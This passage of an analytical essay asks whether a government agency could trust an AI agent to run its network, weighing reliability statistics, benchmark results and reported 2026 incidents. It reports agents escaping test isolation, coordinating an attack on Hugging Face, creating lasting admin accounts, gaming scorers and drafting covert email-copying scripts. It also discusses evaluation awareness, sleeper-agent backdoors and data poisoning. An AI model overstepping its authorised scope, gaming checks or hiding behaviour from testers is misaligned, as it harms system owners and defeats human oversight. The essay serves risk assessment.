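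*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as too pessimistic. A different method gives a smaller number, but not a much more useful one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assume no prior knowledge of the failure rate and update on the failure-free record. They find that after any failure-free period, there is an even chance that the system will run for at least as long again before it fails. An agency that wanted an even chance of a century without failure would therefore first need a century of failure-free operation.

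### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Designers of aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system just met that limit, engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

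The agency's requirement is much looser. One catastrophe a century is about one per million hours, which falls in the range that Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability". The 300-year figure therefore comes from trying to demonstrate a fairly ordinary level of reliability by watching one system, not from applying aviation standards to an office network.

Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control program that reached one level of reliability after being tested for 22 times its average time between failures at that point. When it was nearly four times as reliable, total testing time had risen to 70 times its new average. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults early, so those that remain are rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about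 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures.

### Simulation, prior evidence and backups

One reply is that the agency could simulate the 300 years. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish very high reliability for a slow system if engineers can run the tests much faster than real time. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. The agency makes slightly less than one change a minute during the working day, and it could test thousands of copies of the agent at once.

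If each trial takes an hour, 10,000 simulated networks could complete 30 million trials in about four months. Fu and colleagues paid an average of $3.28 in model fees each time OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to repair a broken system. At that price, the fees for 30 million trials would be about $98 million, which a national government could afford.

The harder problem is making the simulation representative. Test networks can be quite realistic. *NetConfArena* (2026), for example, has agents configure several devices in emulated networks, using the manufacturers' own command languages. But the agency's simulation would have to include the machine from 2019 that the agency has forgotten about. The agency would also need to recognise a bad outcome. Fu and colleagues watched each system for three minutes after the agent had finished, which is long enough to catch a crash but not a certificate setting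 that stops payments in eleven months. Littlewood and Strigini also knew of no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to predict the figure in another.

Prior evidence can also shorten the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that background knowledge is especially valuable when no failure has yet occurred, and that ignoring it for the sake of caution can backfire. Ashmore (2014) maintains in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Both points seem right, but the background knowledge has to be very strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must more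 or less believe it before the test starts.

A developer's good track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If we initially consider all success rates equally likely, then after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even if all eight of a developer's previous models had met the agency's standard, the ninth would have only a 90% chance of meeting it, and nobody has shown that any model meets it.

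The most promising reply is to back up the agent with a separate safeguard. Suppose the agent makes a potentially catastrophic change once in 10,000 changes, and the safeguard fails to contain one in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, a catastrophe gets through once in 10 million changes. The agency could then test the agent on 30,000 changes and the safeguard on 3,000 dangerous ones, instead of running 30 million trials. British nuclear guidance took a similar approach in the early 1990s, according to Littlewood and Strigini. It barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to depend on separate safety mechanisms.

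Multiplying the two failure rates works only if the failures are independent, and for two pieces of software they usually aren't. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle. Using different versions still helps, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence of some gain over a single version in *Modelling software design diversity*.

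The agency should therefore prefer safeguards that don't depend on any model's judgement to having a second model review the first. One such safeguard is an offline copy of the pension database that the agent has no credentials to delete. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could reach them, so a single bad decision destroyed both the data and the backups.

### When a clean record stops counting

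The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays the same, which is doubtful on a real network. The agency's agent might handle two quiet years perfectly and then meet a new benefit scheme, a merger with another department and an attack in the same month. Its 200,000 clean changes would be good evidence about quiet years. (They would also be weaker evidence if the agent behaved differently whenever it recognised a test.)

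Model updates cause more trouble because they arrive so often. If the developer replaces the model every six months, no version gets past 50,000 changes at the agency. Even a perfect record then leaves an upper bound of six catastrophes a year. Some of the evidence about the old version presumably carries over to the new one, but nobody has a good way to measure how much. The agency could refuse updates to keep a version whose behaviour it knows, but it would miss repairs to known faults, and the developer might withdraw the old version anyway.

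A software update can end an excellent reliability record, as it did for American telephone switches. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell system's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T had loaded new software onto its 114 long-distance switches a few weeks earlier. When one switch recovered from a minor fault, its messages caused neighbouring switches to reset, and their recovery messages did the same to others. The network was disrupted for about nine hours.

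That was also a common-mode failure. The switches were in different cities, but they all ran the same faulty code. AI agents could fail the same way on a larger scale if many operators use the same model.

Agencies that share a model can accumulate test results faster, but the rule of three requires independent trials, and copies of one model facing similar patches in the same week don't provide them. If 300 agencies of the same size ran the same version, they would complete 30 million changes in a year, and a year without failures would appear to satisfy the rule. A flaw triggered only by a rare condition could still be hidden in all 300 agencies, then cause failures in all of them on the day the condition arises.

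Sharing a model across agencies would also concentrate the damage, as sharing one among the agency's 60 administrators would. Suppose each of the 300 agencies expects one catastrophe a century. If the failures are independent, about three agencies suffer one each year, and the others can lend them staff and equipment. But if the failures all share one cause, every agency suffers its catastrophe at the same time, about once a century.

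### How agents performed on operations work in 2026

Published tests focus more on repairing broken systems than on making routine changes, and agents often failed them. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) set up 90 faults in live cloud applications and gave each agent three attempts at each. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.7% of attempts. The figure fell to 53.7% when the testers added minor, unrelated disturbances. Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit their initial diagnosis.

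Unfamiliar faults were harder for Claude Code, which succeeded 60.8% of the time on problems that Clark and colleagues had taken from older benchmarks but 28.2% of the time on new kinds of failure. (It did better on the new kinds with the disturbances added, at 48.7%, which is odd and probably due to there being only 13 of them.) In one problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Claude Code and a specialised agent called Stratus failed to understand the dependency, blaming the application every time and never proposing to check the disk. Agents also repaired between 22% and 62% of the faults they had misdiagnosed, so a successful repair is only modest evidence that the agent understood the problem.

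Fu and colleagues have since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 faults in realistic business applications. They gave each agent an hour, then checked whether service had recovered under continuing traffic, whether the repair survived a restart, and whether the agent had made only permitted changes. Over 3,000 trials, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

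The way the agents failed is more informative than their failure rate. In 1,638 trials the agent took every action in the reference solution, yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service recovered. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, sometimes because it had fixed a setting and then changed it again. Across all the trials, 448 failures involved an agent changing a setting outside the permitted list. More reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

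Agents did even worse in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test that runs continuously. The most successful agent resolved 1 of 57 faults from start to finish with one model and 2 of 59 with another. Neither model was among the strongest available, so these figures probably don't show what the best agents could do.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for the agency's 100,000 changes, most of which are routine. Benchmark designers choose hard problems, partly so that the models don't all score 100%. An agent that fails to repair a fault also hasn't necessarily made anything worse. But a network's administrator has to handle hard problems too, and changing settings outside the permitted list is a problem even in routine work.

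METR, an organisation that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour for 50% success but only about 15 minutes for 80%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

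Even an 80% success rate is far too low for a network, because the agency's agent would get 20,000 changes wrong every year. When the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the type of curve METR uses implies that the odds of failure are roughly proportional to the length of the task. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, extending that curve gives 99.99% reliability on tasks of about six seconds, and one failure in 10 million on tasks of about six milliseconds. These figures are not a forecast, because METR has no data anywhere near such reliability. A longer 50% horizon is strong evidence that agents can do harder work, but weak evidence about how often they will fail at easy work.

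### How often people and ordinary software fail

Human administrators are still the fair comparison, but figures on their mistakes are scarce. Surveys often report what share of outages people caused, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody counts the changes that went well.

Engineers who assess industrial plants use general estimates of human error. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a British method from the 1980s, assigns an error rate of about 3 in 1,000 to someone who changes a system's state by following a procedure with some checking. At that rate the agency's staff would make 300 errors a year, most of them presumably harmless or soon corrected. The agency's own incident records would be a better guide than this generic estimate if it kept them properly.

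Direct comparisons between people and automated systems are even rarer. In one cited by Fu and colleagues, Junming Chen and colleagues found that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. People did far better in this test, but they still failed to safely repair about one fault in 15.

Conventional automation fails as well. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted many websites and apps. Amazon traced it to the software that maintains internet addresses for one of its databases in northern Virginia. Several copies of a program were applying address plans, for resilience. One copy ran late and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy, cleaning up out-of-date plans, then deleted the old plan while it was in use. This left the database with no address, and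 engineers had to repair the damage by hand because the automation couldn't. The database was back in about three hours, but the knock-on problems lasted most of the day.

Amazon's software followed fixed rules and involved no AI agent. A rare order of events exposed a fault that earlier successful runs had not. The extra copies protected Amazon against a broken machine, but they all shared the same design flaw.

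A comparison with existing staff also needs far less testing. Suppose the agency's administrators cause a serious but recoverable interruption once in 10,000 changes, or ten times a year. By the rule of three, 30,000 changes without such an interruption would show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is no higher. The agency could collect those in under four months, and repeat the test after each model update if updates weren't too frequent.

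The agency can't run such a test for the irreversible changes. It can't show even that its human administrators destroy the pension records less than once a century. But it can draw on decades of experience with human administrators at thousands of other organisations, and it has offline backups in case that experience proves a poor guide. If an AI agent had the power to delete both the records and the backups, the agency would have no comparable experience to draw on and no backups it could count on.

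## Why good intentions are a separate question from competence

An agent can install patches flawlessly and still take permissions that nobody gave it. Competence tests would not reveal this, because they measure whether an agent can do a job, not what else it might do. "Intentions" here means what a system is disposed to pursue and which limits it keeps to, including when nobody is watching. The word describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness.

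### Telling an intention from a mistake

William James offered a test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card, whereas if a wall separates him from Juliet, Romeo finds a way round it. By this test, a system is pursuing an end if it takes another route towards the same end when the first is blocked.

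Suppose the benefits agency's agent opens a firewall port that should have stayed shut. If it got the port number wrong, closing the port solves the problem. If it opened the port deliberately to allow a connection, it may later allow the same connection by changing another rule. The log entry looks identical in both cases, so managers can rarely tell from one action whether it was a mistake or deliberate.

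These dispositions come largely from training, which rewards results and so makes any behaviour that earns a reward more common, including behaviour the developer never wanted. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes an example of this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In a training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for doing so.

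### Where errors and bad intentions show up

An employer who samples small transactions will soon notice if a bookkeeper can't add, but may never notice if she steals. Poor arithmetic causes mistakes in both the petty cash and the payroll, whether or not the auditor is visiting, and some of those mistakes cost the bookkeeper money. A bookkeeper who steals may keep perfect petty cash for years, because her best opportunity is a large sum that nobody will check.

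Errors of competence are roughly independent of an agent's opportunities to misbehave. Agents make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems, and emergencies are often unfamiliar, but these mistakes don't depend on the log server being down. An agent with bad intentions may act on them only when the stakes are high or it has a good chance of success, and a trial on low-risk changes meets neither condition.

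Greater competence reduces the risk of mistakes but increases the risk that an attempted takeover succeeds. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent tries to take control it hasn't been given. If it succeeds one time in ten, the expected number of takeovers is one in 1,000 years. If a better model succeeds nine times in ten, the expected number rises to nine, even though the model is no more likely to try. The better model will also make fewer mistakes in its ordinary work, so managers will probably be more willing to give it control.

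### What a clean record does to a 5% suspicion

Suppose the managers think there is a 95% chance that their agent always behaves well and a 5% chance that it does so only when it believes someone is observing it. They give it 1,000 trials in which it believes it is observed, and it passes every one. Both kinds of agent would have passed, so the managers should keep their estimate at 5%, even after a million more such trials.

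The trials become informative if the badly disposed agent sometimes slips, for instance by mistaking a test for real work. Let p be the initial probability that the agent is badly disposed, s the chance that such an agent slips in any one trial, and n the number of clean trials. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after n clean trials is

p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.05, s = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the term (1 − s)ⁿ is about 0.368. The probability is then 0.0184 / (0.0184 + 0.95), or about 1.9%.

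| Chance of a slip in each trial | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | just under 5% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.0002% | practically zero |

The managers don't know which row applies to their agent. The slip rate is the share of tests that the agent mistakes for real work, multiplied by the chance that it then misbehaves. If it mistakes one test in 50 and misbehaves in one in 20 of those, it slips once in 1,000 trials. A more perceptive agent that mistakes only one test in 5,000, and then misbehaves at the same rate, slips once in 100,000, so the managers learn almost nothing from 1,000 clean trials.

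The formula assumes that there are only these two kinds of agent, that the slip rate is constant, that trials are independent and that the testers notice every slip. It also assumes that a well-disposed agent never commits the violation, so a single violation would raise the probability that the agent is badly disposed to 100%. That is too harsh, because well-disposed agents make mistakes. If a well-disposed agent would commit the same violation by accident once in 10,000 trials, and a badly disposed agent once in 1,000, a violation on the first trial raises the probability from 5% to about 34%.

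The 5% figure is invented. But even 1.9% is about 1 in 53, and few employers would give a person control of the payroll, logs and backups at those odds.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Software can detect a test without being conscious. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected laboratory emissions tests. The software applied full emissions controls in the laboratory and relaxed them on the road, so more laboratory tests would have produced more clean results. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2015, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

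Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to do something similar in training. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises a test or acts as if it has. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 set-ups.

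Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action before it acted, and its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. They could not rule out that some of this improvement came from models recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and covert action fell when the researchers made the models more aware of this and rose when they made them less aware.

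The models in that study are now old, and the scenarios were artificial. A model could also produce the same result without waiting for a chance to misbehave, just as most people who drive more carefully near a police car have no plan to speed later. Either way, the measured rate would be too optimistic for the agency, which wants to know how the agent behaves in ordinary use. Testers can try to make a test harder to recognise, but nobody can be sure how often they succeed.

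### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave each agent a program to break into and one flaw to use, and told the agent it would fail if it got in any other way. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

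The isolation failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers.

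Impossible tasks caused much of this behavior. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in. When they couldn't complete a task in the permitted way, they tried one alternative after another.

The agents' motive is less clear. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two accounts may not differ much. In an automated analysis of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had got in. OpenAI had never set up such a check,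 and by METR's account the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

The agents often knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents using the message channel at the time quickly joined in. One agent did call the activity malicious and stayed out, and another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

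An earlier episode, on 26 June, is closer to the agency's concern. Agents in the same kind of test gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal services, then created administrator accounts that would outlast their original access. If the agency let an agent create accounts, the agent could create lasting ones like these without breaking into anything.

The attack and the number of agents are well established, but METR's percentages about motives are rougher. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates in question and could remove non-public material from the report. They had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that those copies misled it. At least 96 transcripts also contained actions that agents had falsified,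 apparently as small experiments.

### Other incidents and tests in 2026

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that were affected.

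These cases are weaker evidence of bad intentions. The exercises were supposed to have fictional targets, and according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise. An agent that respects its limits but misjudges where they are has a competence problem. However, *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the three models involved behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The Hindustan Times reports that an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off, while Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a business's user data and deleted records.

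Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 1,000 runs would see no incident about 96% of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found much higher rates in a smaller set of cyber tests, recording 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The Hindustan Times describes them as attempts at social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) and attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show which model is worse.

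The 19 actions affected 10 runs, but would have affected about 18 if they had been scattered at random. With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that an agent that has overstepped once is more likely to do so again in the same run. It is also a reason to doubt calculations that treat every action as an independent trial.

The institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers that they rely on.)

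The figures count completed attacks, so they combine willingness with ability. Astra's figure is nearly five times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but this doesn't show that Astra is five times as willing to attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often and failed more. The combined figure is probably more useful to a network's owner, since it measures what would have happened.

OpenAI's next model had a problem with limits too. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem and acting on it. The test results also show that a newer model from an experienced developer won't necessarily keep to its limits better than the last one.

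On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident that, at least in the Hindustan Times account, did not involve a cyber exam. After its context (the working text a model can refer to) was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training intended to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. If so, an attempt to protect the model from outsiders caused it to develop a dangerous habit.

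Other disclosures are harder to use. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers six incidents from September, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers four from October, including two that OpenAI rated critical. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. According to *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (Infobae, 2026), he alleges that it lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and made only 27 of those cases public. Even if he proves this, nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs there were.

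### How much of this applies to a pension network

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the agent's job was to attack something, so the attacks are not very surprising. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. A patching agent at the benefits agency would work alone or in a small group, and most of its tasks would be possible.

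Administrators often receive tickets they can't complete as written, because a password has expired or a supplier has gone out of business. OpenAI found agents trying to get around obstacles like these while training on ordinary office tasks. In May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through an internal service to get them. Another had to set a particular update time on a social media post. The site offered no way to do this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time there.

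In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user had asked only for a booking. This is a single second-hand case, but it happened when an ordinary customer was using the assistant normally.

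A stronger objection is that the July results came from models running without some safeguards. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could reduce their tendency to break into out-of-scope systems by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are large improvements, so applying the July results directly to a commercial product exaggerates the risk.

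But the experiments measured a relative reduction, and OpenAI was assessing its own product. If a model oversteps in 29.2% of hard cases, a hundredfold reduction would still leave it overstepping in about 1 in 340. An agent with administrative control might also be able to switch these safeguards off, just as it could edit the logs.

Others point out that the agents were after a score and meant no harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Score-seeking gives an agent a reason to cheat when its task is going badly, but no reason to sabotage pensions. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people, and mostly aimed their deception at the automated scorer. So the incident is strong evidence that agents will overstep to finish a task, but it gives little reason to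 think that any of them is waiting for a chance to do damage.

Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in, even if the motive was harmless. The agency will also score its agent on measures such as uptime or the number of tickets closed, and an agent might improve either score by deleting the records of failures. Baier's account of trust in terms of ill will would miss this problem, since the agents bore Hugging Face no ill will. Hawley's account in terms of commitments fits better, because an owner can specify an authorised scope in advance and check that the agent stays within it.

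Talk of intentions may also mislead managers into looking for malice or blaming the model for a developer's mistakes. The Decoder reports that METR puts "motives" in quotation marks when it asks companies to investigate such incidents. Managers who dislike the word can instead ask whether the agent keeps to its authorised scope even when that means failing the task, which takes the same evidence to answer.

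Nobody has published how often AI systems overstep during routine patching under normal safeguards. The closest figures are those already mentioned for operations work, where coding agents with vague instructions overstepped in more than half of runs. Those tests don't show how much of the overstepping came from confusion and how much from pursuing the goal regardless of the consequences.

Most of the agency's 100,000 changes a year would give an agent no reason to overstep, because the authorised route works. Suppose that 100 of them can't be completed as written, and that the agent oversteps in 8% of those, roughly the share of runs in which the UK institute saw overstepping. The agent would then commit eight violations a year. Managers who reviewed 1,000 changes at random would have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding any of them. They would do much better to read the 100 tickets that the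 agent couldn't complete as written.

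## Trusting the developer, the supply chain and everyone who can influence the system

The benefits agency's agent could keep to its authorised scope, as far as it could tell, and still serve somebody else's purpose. Its developer decides how it behaves, a government can give the developer orders, a saboteur could tamper with its training, and strangers can write text that the agent will read and might mistake for genuine instructions. Managers who read all 100 of the tickets the agent couldn't complete might find no trace of any of this.

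### What the developer decides

The developer chooses what a model refuses to do, whose instructions it puts first, and when a new version replaces the old one. Customers can see only some of these choices. Suppose the agency's agent recommends where to store backups, and its developer has a stake in one of two equally suitable storage companies. If the developer has biased the agent to recommend that company 60% of the time, each recommendation will still look reasonable. The agency would need about 100 recommendations for an even chance of detecting the bias, and it would have to know that the two companies were equally good.

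Restrictions a developer announces openly cause a different problem, which reached the American courts in 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) traces the dispute to contract talks in which Anthropic refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use whatever it bought for any lawful purpose. In February the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

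Two courts then disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the company had no backdoor into models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised, and that the company's motives didn't matter, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and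 openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Lin's finding about backdoors is compatible with the majority's fear, because a developer with no way into a deployed model can still change the next version. A developer that publishes its limits and sticks to them is trustworthy on Hawley's account, which treats trustworthiness as keeping commitments. A customer whose plans don't fit those limits may still reasonably buy elsewhere.

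The benefits agency has no plans for autonomous weapons, so vaguer restrictions matter more to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the model's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity among other subjects, too broad. During an attack, an agent with such safeguards might refuse to check whether the attackers' method works on the pension servers. The agency can test for this before signing a contract and after each update.

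### Thompson's compiler

Some influences leave nothing for a customer to find, even in ordinary software. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained how in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, considered the compiler, the program that turns source code, which people can read, into the binary code that a machine runs. Compilers are programs too, and programmers use the old compiler to build the new one. His attack had three steps:

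1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself and inserted both alterations into the result.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source code.

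After that, the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean, but every new compiler still contained the secret password trick. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that trusting the people who wrote the code may matter more.

David A. Wheeler worked out a partial defence in his doctoral dissertation. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the two match exactly, the suspect compiler is clean unless the unrelated one contains the same trick.

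Thompson's argument about compilers seems to apply with more force to trained models. The training data and training program correspond to the source code, and the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) correspond to the binary. Nobody can read all the data, or predict from reading it how the model will behave. Wheeler's defence also fails, because it needs two builds to be identical, and two training runs generally don't produce identical weights. Developers use existing models to write training examples for new ones and grade their answers, so a hidden disposition could pass from one model to the next, although probably less reliably than Thompson's password did.

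### Tampering with training

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The result might be a hidden loyalty, which is a tendency to favour a particular person, company or government without telling the user. This behaviour might appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or date.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. A saboteur therefore may not need to control a fixed share of the training data. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to plant and notice, and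 13 billion parameters is small for a modern model.

*Sleeper Agents*, an earlier experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, planted a more dangerous behaviour. Their models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The experiment showed that such behaviour can last, but it did not show that an outsider could easily plant it, because the researchers controlled the training. Neither experiment made a model loyal to anyone.

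Testing is a poor way to find a trigger. A trigger made of eight random letters could be any of about 209 billion strings. The 30 million simulated trials that could show the agency's agent to be competent would cover roughly one in 7,000 of them, even if each trial tried a different string.

### How the UK inspected Huawei's equipment

British telephone companies used network equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government worried about the security risks. In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, with a senior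 Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that HCSEC carried out 42 evaluations of individual products and four of whole deployments in 2019, and had 39 staff at the end of that year. When inspectors found a flaw, they told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, they could delay giving Huawei the details.

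The inspectors had source code, but they also had to check that it matched the binaries the operators ran. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the goal of routinely showing that the installed binary matched one built from the source code in Banbury. By the 2020 report the centre had shown this for eight product builds, but each match still required a special project. Four operators were also running five versions of the same 5G base station, which multiplied the inspectors' work. Even a perfect match would not have ruled out the compiler attack Thompson described, since a corrupted compiler used for both builds would have put the same flaw in each.

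The board became less confident as the inspectors learned more. In its *2016 Annual Report*, it was content that the UK had sufficiently mitigated any risk from Huawei's involvement. By its *2018 Annual Report*, it could give only limited assurance of this, and its *Annual Report 2021* reported no overall improvement in software quality during 2020. The number of known flaws rose sharply in 2019, but the NCSC attributed this to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to a further decline in Huawei's products.

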